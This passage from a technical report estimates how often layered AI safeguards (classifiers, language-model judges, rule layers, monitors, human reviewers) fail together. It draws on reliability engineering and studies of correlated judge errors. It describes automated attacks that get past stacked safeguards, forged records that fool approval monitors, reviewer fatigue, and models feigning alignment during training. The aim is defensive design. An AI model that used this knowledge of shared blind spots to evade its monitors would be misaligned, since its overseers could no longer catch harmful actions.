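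Field data suggest that such values can be too low. Hauge and colleagues worked with staff at six Norwegian oil and gas facilities to review about 12,000 maintenance notices. They looked for dangerous failures that had gone undetected until a test or a real demand, and counted how many shared a cause. Their new values for β ranged from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) later revised its values using more operating experience.

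Even with failure records, the estimated share of failures that happen together depends on the method of counting. Among 346 level transmitters, 54 had failed dangerously, and 13 of those failures came from three events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. One standard formula divides 13 by 54 and gives 24%. A second treats each of the three events as a double failure and gives 13%. A third depends on how many transmitters could have failed together, and gives 18% if that number is nine. For the fleet, using 24% instead of 13% would almost halve the permitted miss rate of each stage.

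Nuclear operators have pooled their records to better estimate how often components fail together. Since 1994, an international project has collected reports of common-cause failures at plants in nine countries, including their root causes and what linked the affected components. AI developers have no comparable collection.

### Why those values don't carry over to AI

An AI company can't simply take 5% or 10% from these sources. IEC lists the annex containing IEC 61508's checklist under a title that limits the method to "hardware-related" common cause failures. Putting two models on separate servers would earn points for separation, but a disguise that gets past one model may get past the other wherever they run. Unlike valves, AI safeguards also face opponents who search for weaknesses the safeguards share.

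A company also cannot safely copy a value of β from another AI deployment. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the diversity of a set of safeguards depends on the safeguards, the attacker and the protected model together. The illustrative β of 0.05 may also be far too low for similar safeguards. Yang tested two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of harmful actions and both missed the same 5.2%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46.

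Hardware values can still give a company a rough idea of the size of β. Littlewood cites a range of 0.07 to 0.4 from earlier data. He describes a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. If failures were independent, each component could fail on up to 18 demands in 1,000. Allowing realistically for common causes lowers that limit to about 5 in 1,000. A company that has measured nothing would have trouble defending a β below Littlewood's range for models trained on similar data, since engineers found that components failed together even in equipment designed for redundancy.

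### Hard cases are enough to cause joint failures

A company can't count on reducing β to zero by having separate teams build each safeguard, with different staff and no shared code. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that this would not generally make failures independent. They considered all the programs that teams might write to one specification, and the share of them that would fail on each input. That share measures how difficult the input is. Two programs picked at random from this population fail independently on any given input, but when the input is also picked at random, a failure by the first makes a failure by the second more likely, because it is evidence that the input is hard.

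Applied to safeguards, with d standing for the difficulty of a demand, the result is:

**average joint miss rate of two safeguards = (average of d)² + variance of d**

Since a variance can't be negative, the joint miss rate is at least as high as it would be if the safeguards failed independently. The two rates are equal only if every demand is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in practice.

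Suppose 80% of the fleet's demands are easy, and each stage misses 5% of them. The other 20% are hard, perhaps because someone has disguised them, and each stage misses 30% of those. Within each class, the stages miss independently. Overall, each stage misses 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 10% of demands, as in the original calculation.

| Stages | Easy demands missed by all | Hard demands missed by all | Joint miss rate | Under independence |
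|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.000005 | 0.00162 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.00049 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |

Three stages let through 5.5 times the allowance, almost as many as with a β of 0.05, even though no single cause disables them together. The share of hard demands rises with each stage. They make up 20% of all demands, 60% of those that reach the second stage and 90% of those that reach the third.

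Under the beta-factor model, a fourth and fifth stage would add almost nothing, but in this model each further stage still stops about 70% of what reaches it, and five stages would meet the limit. Fitting β to the first two stages would give about 0.12 and predict a joint miss rate of 0.013 for three stages, more than twice the true figure. However, if some demands defeat every safeguard that anyone is likely to build, their share of all demands sets a minimum joint miss rate, just as a common cause does. Before paying for a fourth stage, the company should therefore find out whether the demands that pass the first three are merely hard to catch or practically undetectable with its methods.

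The effect grows when difficulty is concentrated in a few cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a contrived example in which 99% of demands never cause a failure. An average program fails on 0.58% of demands, and both programs in an average pair fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate that independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail once in 5,000 inputs and decide by majority vote. Reaching one failure in a billion would take 5 programs if they failed independently, but 17 with the assumed spread of difficulty.

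These results describe averages over programs that teams might have written. A particular pair of safeguards can do better, and its joint miss rate would be zero if the two never missed the same demand. The company also can't calculate the variance from one classifier and one monitor, because estimating how hard a given demand is would take many separately built safeguards, all tested on it. The theory gives good reason to expect dependence, but the company has to measure the amount by testing its own safeguards together.

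### An experiment with 27 programs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known experimental test of the independence assumption, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In multi-version programming, several teams write the same program and the system follows the majority. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) says interest has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

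Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had checked extensively.

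Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 cases would be expected on which two or more failed, given their separate failure rates. The researchers found 1,255, roughly ten times as many, including two on which eight programs failed. Their test statistic was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

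About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds its results. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all occurred at both universities, so a shared background at one university doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson thought the specification did not cause them either, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

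Redundancy still improved reliability on average. Littlewood and colleagues report that when the researchers combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average failure rate was about a tenth of a single program's. But some of these trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average improvement did not guarantee that any particular system would be reliable.

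The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the work, and the researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed the experiment. Despite the criticism, independence should not be the default assumption, because it is hard to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliabilities that life-critical software needs. The fleet's limit of 1 in 1,000 is far less strict, so its company has a better chance of measuring the joint miss rate directly.

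### Using different methods to offset shared difficulty

Separate teams that use the same methods tend to find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that have to use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two patterns coincide:

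**average joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance of the two difficulties**

A covariance can be negative. Suppose the fleet's classifier checks the wording of each action, while the monitor checks for unusual sequences of actions. Each still misses 30% of a hard fifth of demands and 5% of the rest, but the two hard fifths don't overlap. The two safeguards jointly miss 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5% of demands in each hard fifth and 0.25% in the remaining three fifths. The joint miss rate is 0.75%, lower than the 1% that independence predicts and the 2% for safeguards with the same hard cases.

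Littlewood thought a negative covariance unlikely in practice. Different methods can still help when the covariance is positive, because the joint miss rate is lower when their difficulties coincide less. For the fleet, this favours a monitor that works differently from the classifier over a slightly more accurate one that works the same way. With the shared hard cases above, a monitor that works the same way would have to cut its miss rate on every kind of demand by more than 60% to bring the joint miss rate as low as a different method does with a 10% miss rate.

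Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether enforced differences are worth the drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that keeping versions separate would restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that this communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. The fleet's company would face the same choice if its classifier team discovered a new disguise. Telling the monitor's team would make the two safeguards a little more alike, but staying silent would leave the monitor vulnerable to a disguise the company already knows about.

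## How often AI safeguards fail together in measurements

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often AI safeguards miss the same demands. In 2026, Yang looked for earlier measurements on a stack of safeguards and found only a previous version of the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed. There is more evidence on whether language models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions, which is relevant to the fleet because its classifier and monitor would probably both be language models.

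### Models from different companies share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than other pairs. Accurate models also had more similar errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies.

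Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. If the fleet's company replaces both its classifier and its monitor with stronger models, their separate miss rates may therefore fall faster than their joint miss rate. The researchers also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. A monitor that shares its underlying model with the fleet's agents might be too lenient for the same reason.

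Recent models still often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

For two safeguards, the important number is how often both are wrong, because a safeguard usually has only two possible verdicts and two that are both wrong always give the same one. None of these percentages measures that joint miss rate. The legal test looks better on it, because at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If each model were a safeguard that could block on its own, only 1.6% of demands would get past all of them, but the system would also raise the false alarms of all 15.

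### Counting equivalent layers

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models are wrong together. Nine models from seven families acted as judges, which are models that read something and return a verdict. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

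effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. Mixing model families hardly helped, since the correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

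Most stacks of safeguards don't vote, because any one safeguard can stop a demand. For these Yang defines a different count, the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate:

**equivalent layers = log(joint miss rate) ÷ log(typical miss rate)**

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the separate rates, which for two safeguards is the square root of their product. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of demands count as two layers if they jointly miss 1%, 1.3 layers if they jointly miss 5%, and one layer if they jointly miss 10%. By this measure, Kohli's nine judges count as about 2.6 layers.

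Yang tested safeguards for agents on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were harmful enough to block. A rule layer checked each action's text against 174 fixed patterns, and four language-model judges each gave a verdict. If an escalation to a human counts as a miss, any two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rule layer plus one judge was worth about 1.9 to 2.1. For example, the rule layer missed 13.9% of the harmful actions and one judge missed 10.9%, but both missed only 1.25%, slightly less than the 1.5% that independence predicts.

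All four judges together were worth 1.65 layers, so the third and fourth added little. Adding the rule layer raised the count to 2.8, but this estimate is uncertain because only two harmful actions got past all five safeguards. The true value could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.8. A fifth judge, from a third company, overlapped with the other four as much as they overlapped with each other.

The table applies these counts to the fleet's control analysis, where the classifier and the monitor's stage must meet the limit without refusal training.

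| Pair of stages | Equivalent layers | Joint miss rate if each misses 10% | Catch rate each needs for a joint miss rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 1.2 to 1.4 | 4.0% to 6.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |
| Rule layer and a judge | 1.9 to 2.1 | 0.8% to 1.3% | 96.3% to 97.4% |
| Two independent stages | 2 | 1% | 96.8% |

The last column is an extrapolation, because most of Yang's safeguards missed between 10% and 20% of harmful actions and the layer count may differ for safeguards that miss 1%. Yang also repeated the test with other versions of the models under different conditions. Pairs of judges were still worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, even though one judge missed 31 harmful actions and its newer version had missed 107. Yang's results could therefore give a company some idea of how much two judges overlap, but the company would have to measure their miss rates itself.

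### A different mechanism on unfamiliar ground

The rule layer did well partly because its developers had already adapted it to two of Yang's three collections. They had used one to tune it and had added rules for gaps that the other revealed, and it missed about 6% of harmful actions in these two. It missed 52.9% in the third, which covered subjects the rules did not target, such as cloud services and databases. If the fleet had a rule layer that missed that share of demands and a monitor that independently missed 10%, their joint miss rate would be 5.3%, about the same as the 5.2% for Yang's two overlapping judges.

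Yang also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges miss independently. The test required strong evidence that a miss by one changed the odds of a miss by the other by no more than a factor of two, and none of the four pairs passed. All four passed a looser test, but Yang disregarded that result because a pair of judges that clearly missed the same actions passed too. On 598 risky commands collected by another team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the overlap between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses was about midway between none and complete.

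A safeguard's separate miss rate was a poor guide to what it added to other safeguards. Yang took each possible set of three judges and counted the harmful actions that got past all three but were caught by a fourth safeguard. Over the four sets, the rule layer caught 86 such actions and a fourth judge caught 22, although their miss rates were similar. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges already stopped every additional action those rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions but still caught nine that had passed three judges. If the fleet's company has money for one more safeguard, it should test the candidates on demands that get past its present ones.

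### Testing the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed had an automated attacker try to obtain 100 kinds of harmful behaviour from Vicuna-7B, an older open model, behind seven safeguards. These were a guard model (a separate classifier for prompts and answers), two text filters, two probes of the model's internal activity, a cautionary system prompt, and a method that compares the model's responses to altered copies of a prompt.

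They separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Same behaviours:** whether the same kinds of harm get past two safeguards when the attacker works on each one separately.
- **Same inputs:** whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the correlation formula for a joint miss rate requires.
- **Assembled system:** how often an attacker gets past all the safeguards running together.

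A company cares about the assembled system, and the other two quantities don't determine it.

Leaving out the guard model, correlations between safeguards on the same behaviours were high, from 0.49 to 0.65. But when the researchers attacked the model twice with no safeguards, the two runs also succeeded on much the same behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.026, far too little to distinguish from chance. The safeguards' failures were still correlated, but the overlap could come from the model and the list of behaviours, so the experiment can't attribute it to any particular pairing of safeguards.

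The results for the same inputs show that a correlation can be misleading. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1 on 800 hostile prompts because neither blocked any of them, so the model answered as if neither were there. A count of blocked prompts can also be misleading. On a second model, Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but prevented little harm, because most of those 514 would have failed anyway. Prompts that would have failed anyway are not demands in this report's terms, so blocking them adds nothing to a catch rate.

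The assembled system was weaker than the separate tests implied. The attacker succeeded on 65% to 75% of attempts against each of the six safeguards other than the guard model. Multiplying the six rates, which assumes the safeguards fail independently, gives about 14%. Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for overlap by counting the behaviours on which all six had failed separately, and estimated 47%. When they attacked the six together, the success rate was 57%, compared with 65% against the best one alone. They also assembled four pairs, and no pair did better than its stronger member. Adding the guard model reduced the success rate to 2%, but it was already 3% against the guard model alone.

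False refusals were also more common in combination than separate tests predicted. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. Together they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone, probably because two of the safeguards change what the model reads or how it answers, so the combination behaves in ways that no separate test can reveal. The combined system also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts. The approximate formula for combining false-alarm rates can therefore give too low a rate, even though it assumes that no two safeguards refuse the same harmless prompt.

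Both models are small and old by current standards, and the study covers single prompts instead of long agent tasks. The automated grader was also noisy, changing its verdict on about 5% of repeated judgments. That noise is too small to explain the gap between 3% and 65%, but it makes the finer comparisons between safeguards unreliable. The guard model's result also depended on the kind of attack. A second kind got past it 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many tries.

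### Monitors that read the same evidence

Safeguards can also fail together because they rely on the same false information. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this on an AI agent that pays invoices. Each of twelve monitors used one of four small open models to check payments against one of three records: the supplier's invoice, the company's own file on the supplier, or the supplier's web portal. The main experiment had 6,560 test cases, and Zanolini fixed the predictions and the criteria for judging them in advance.

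When an attack reliably led monitors to approve a fraudulent payment, those monitors had all read the same corrupted record. In 99.9% of 3,120 fraud cases, all the mistaken approvals came from monitors reading the same record. Sharing a record, unlike sharing a model, strongly predicted which monitors would approve a fraud together. Frontier models did no better against forged records. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra gave wrong verdicts exactly when the record they read was false, so three highly capable monitors reading the same forged invoice would all approve the payment.

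The design explains part of this result, because a false record could only mislead the monitors that read it. The more informative finding is that nothing the attacker showed all twelve monitors reliably made any of them approve a fraud. Attackers did get many of the small models to block correct payments, and those failures spread across all three records. The closed frontier models almost never made that mistake.

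Counting votes handles these two kinds of failure badly. Four monitors read each record, so one false record can produce four votes for a fraud, and a safe threshold has to be more than four votes. But with a high threshold, a few mistaken monitors can block a correct payment. Zanolini's alternative approves a payment only if the monitors in favour have read at least two different records. Under attack, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best weighted vote and 57% for a simple majority. The two-record rule and the weighted vote each approved about 0.1% of frauds.

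One of Zanolini's main predictions, that some approval rule could withstand every attack in the experiment, failed. In one attack on a correct payment, only the readers of the invoice still voted to approve. A forged invoice would produce the same pattern of votes, so no rule could tell the two cases apart. Adding an ordinary program that compared the payment with the company's own file solved the problem for all the measured attacks. The program can't be persuaded, but a false entry in the file would still cause it to err.

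All of this comes from one invented payment task, in which three separate records happened to contain the same facts. Many of the fleet's actions would have no such records. For a message to a customer, for instance, the only thing to check against may be the conversation that led to it.

### Where the studies conflict

In these studies, two language models reading the same text gave much less protection than two independent safeguards would, and using models from different companies changed little. The results conflict on whether combining different mechanisms helps. Yang found almost no overlap between rules and judges, while Alotaibi and Ahmed found no clear difference between combinations of mechanisms. But their experiment was unlikely to reveal one, because most of their safeguards stopped almost nothing and the guard model stopped almost everything. Yang's safeguards all caught a useful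 share of harmful actions, but they were tested on a fixed set of cases, with no attacker adapting to them. Neither study shows how rules and judges overlap when someone is trying to get past both.

The studies also differ on how much of the overlap comes from cases that are hard for every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71% of the correlation to difficulty on one model and 34% on the other. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which other safeguards help score difficulty and how escalations are counted. Kohli finds that difficulty explains only 7% of the gap between the judges' accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, or 13.5% with a finer scale.

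These figures use different definitions of difficulty. For Alotaibi and Ahmed, a behaviour is difficult if attacks rarely get the unprotected model to produce it. For Yang, an action is difficult if other safeguards miss it, and for Kohli, an item is difficult if people disagree about it. Kohli's low figure suggests that models share mistakes on items that people find easy. If so, the fleet's staff would have to run every safeguard on the same large set of demands and see which ones get past them all, because they couldn't find the shared misses by picking out the demands that look hard to them.

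The disagreement also leaves open how much another stage would help, because that depends on whether the shared misses are hard cases or a blind spot common to all the models. Kohli's results suggest a common blind spot, since five judges provided 90% of the independence that all nine did.

### Choosing mechanisms and evidence for the fleet

The fleet's cheapest option, a second language model reading the same proposed action, has the weakest evidence behind it. A rule layer complements a language-model classifier better than a second model does wherever the company can specify dangerous actions in advance, such as deleting a production database or sending money to a new account. For actions that the rules don't cover, the company should assume the rule layer catches nothing.

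Safeguards that use different mechanisms can still fail together if they rely on the same false evidence. Suppose 1% of the fleet's demands come with a falsified customer request, and both the classifier and the monitor rely on that request. Both would miss those demands, which adds 0.01 to the joint miss rate before refusal training, ten times the allowance. If the monitor instead checked a separate record that was falsified independently, also 1% of the time, both records would be false for only 1 demand in 10,000. But two sources that draw on one upstream feed count as one, as Zanolini points out, and in a control analysis the company would also have to exclude any record that the agents can edit.

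For a database deletion, the classifier could read the command, the monitor could look up the customer's request in a ticket system that the agents can't write to, and a short program could check that a recent backup exists. These checks use different mechanisms and different evidence. They would still share some causes of failure, such as a hijacked customer account, so the company would have to test them as one system.

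Developers can do refusal training in several ways and might hope to count each as a separate stage. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that pretends to be aligned during training and tasks that are as hard to evaluate as to perform. Combining them therefore gives little reason to count refusal training as more than one stage.

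Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which detects and changes concepts in a model's internal activity. In their table, both techniques clearly fail only when a model generalises from its training in a dangerous way. Their comparison is based on argument and published work and contains no failure rates, so it can help in choosing which techniques to test together but can't supply a number for a fault tree. It is also tentative in places. For example, they mark the technique of iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but describe it in the text as possibly prone to both.

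### When an escalation counts as a catch

All of these comparisons depend on what counts as a miss, which is unclear when a judge refers an action to a human. One of Yang's judges allowed only 8 of the 560 harmful actions outright but referred another 47. Counting referrals as catches makes this judge the most accurate of the four, with a miss rate of 1.4%, but counting them as misses raises the rate to 9.8%, which is ordinary.

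Counting referrals as catches rather than misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that escalated most. It made that judge's errors look the least correlated with those of the other judges. It also made the judge appear to stop 21 harmful actions that three others had missed, although 8 of those were referrals. Half of the apparent advantage of using another company's model disappeared when referrals counted as misses.

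Yang had no human reviewers, so it reports both versions. For a deployment with reviewers, the right figure lies between the two. If the fleet's reviewer correctly confirmed 90% of the 47 referrals, about 5 would get through in addition to the 8 that the judge allowed, for a miss rate of 2.3%. If the reviewer confirmed half of the referrals, the miss rate would be 5.6%.

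## What human review can be credited with

The fleet's fault tree assumes that the reviewer confirms 90% of the harmful actions the monitor flags. The evidence for that figure depends on the job the company gives the reviewer. A reviewer can confirm or clear the cases a monitor has flagged, approve every action of a consequential kind before it takes effect, or audit a random sample of actions.

### The reviewer's workload

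About 10 harmful actions a year reach the fleet's monitor, which flags 9 of them along with about 100,000 harmless ones. So roughly 1 flag in 11,000 marks a harmful action. A reviewer who handled every flag would read 274 a day and come across a harmful action about once every six weeks.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives some idea of how long each case takes. Eighty volunteers approved or denied actions that an AI agent proposed, and the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much information the screen showed. The table assumes that each case takes 30 seconds, that 1% of the fleet's actions are consequential enough to need approval, and that, as in the fault tree, 4.2 harmful actions a year get past every safeguard.

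| Job | Cases per year | Harmful cases among them | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the monitor's flags | 100,000 | 9 | 830 hours |
| Approve every consequential action | 1 million | Up to 10 | 8,300 hours |
| Audit a random 1% of actions | 1 million | 0.04 | 8,300 hours |

Confirming flags at thirty seconds each would take only about half of one person's working year, but thirty seconds may not be enough to recognise a well-disguised harm. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. People who found the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8. Those times include the programming itself, so they overstate how long a review takes. Still, at 10.8 minutes a flag, the fleet would need 18,000 hours of review a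 year, or about eleven full-time staff.

Having a person approve every consequential action takes more work than having them confirm flags, but unlike confirming flags, it counts as a separate barrier. The drawback is that only about 1 in 100,000 of the actions they review would be harmful.

### Why people miss rare cases

People are much more likely to miss things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of simulated baggage-screening images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Other researchers have since found the same effect with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. Training doesn't remove it, since radiologists and airport screeners were also susceptible in studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

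*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The effect resembles raising a classifier's threshold. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Telling people after each case whether they had been right made the shift larger, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. Small studies found larger shifts than large ones, so the average shift may be an overestimate.

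Few of these experiments used targets as rare as 1 in 100, let alone 1 in 11,000. The closest evidence is from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The fleet's real flags are over ten times rarer than 0.15%. Reading an agent's commands is a different task from searching an image, so the 27% doesn't apply directly, but it makes an assumed catch rate of 90% hard to defend.

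Some misses are slips, in which a person gets used to answering "nothing there" and responds too quickly. A short delay during which reviewers can take back a decision might recover those. Others come from lapses of attention, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider the main cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

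### People overseeing agents

The largest test of people approving agents' actions found a catch rate far below 90%. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

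Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. But the results are consistent with behaviour in real use, where users approve 97% of permission requests. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently do scrutinise its work when they get one substantial decision instead of many small ones.

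Reviewers also stop more unsafe actions when they have better information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people who saw only a short description of each action stopped 45% of the unsafe ones. Those who also saw the exact command, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps stopped 68%. The rate was 76% when the same facts were arranged around the action's consequences, but the study was too small to establish that the arrangement caused the increase. Half of the requests were malicious, so these rates are probably higher than the same people would achieve when harm is rare.

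A reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that they caught the defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between.

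Scrutiny may also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so the agents may have improved. Still, the fleet's company can't assume that a reviewer's catch rate measured in the first month will last.

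Some reviewers stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking. In a fault tree, these cases are gaps in coverage, which don't depend on how accurate a reviewer is.

### Which machine the reviewer defers to

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own. The paper also argues that extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires.

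For the fleet, the effect of deference on the catch rate depends on the reviewer's job. A reviewer who checks the monitor's flags and defers to it will confirm them, which catches harm but also blocks harmless work. After thousands of false flags, however, the reviewer has good reason to stop trusting the monitor and may start to trust the agent's explanation of its actions. A reviewer who approves or audits actions that the monitor has passed, and defers to it, will miss the harm it missed. The company could reduce both problems by having reviewers record a judgment from the logged commands before they see the monitor's verdict or the agent's explanation.

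### When more flags mean fewer catches

If attention runs out, a monitor that flags more can leave the deployment less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches everything up to a capacity of C cases and then loses two percentage points with each further case, down to a floor of 20%:

**catch rate at case number n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))**

In a simulation with 125 agent actions and a review capacity of 50, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 72% of actions let 22% through. With a capacity of 10, sending every action let 69% of the dangerous ones through, and sending the best share, 64% of actions, let 56% through.

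Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to people, so the simulation shows what follows if reviewers tire in this way. Under the same curve, a single reviewer who handles the fleet's 274 flags each day, has a capacity of 50 and recovers overnight would have an average catch rate of 40% over the day. The monitor and reviewer together would then catch 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%.

Suppose the company raises the monitor's threshold until it flags only 80% of demands. If its scores are distributed like the classifier's, false flags fall to 21,000 a year, or 58 a day. The reviewer then catches almost 99% of the harmful actions that are flagged, so the stage catches 79% of all demands, more than twice as many as at the original threshold. The company could also keep the original threshold and split its 274 daily flags among six reviewers instead of one, which would keep each of them within capacity.

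*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When the queue exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. For the fleet, the reviewer's capacity would then limit how fast the agents may work.

### Adding a second reviewer

The company might have two people check each flag and let the action proceed only if both clear it. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and they err independently, both miss 1%. Nuclear engineers have used a more cautious rule since 1983, when Swain and Guttmann published it in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence based on how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. A formula then uses k, the second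 task's failure probability on its own, to give the chance that the second task fails once the first has failed.

| Dependence | Chance that the second check fails after the first | With k = 0.1 | Both reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.1 | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.229 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

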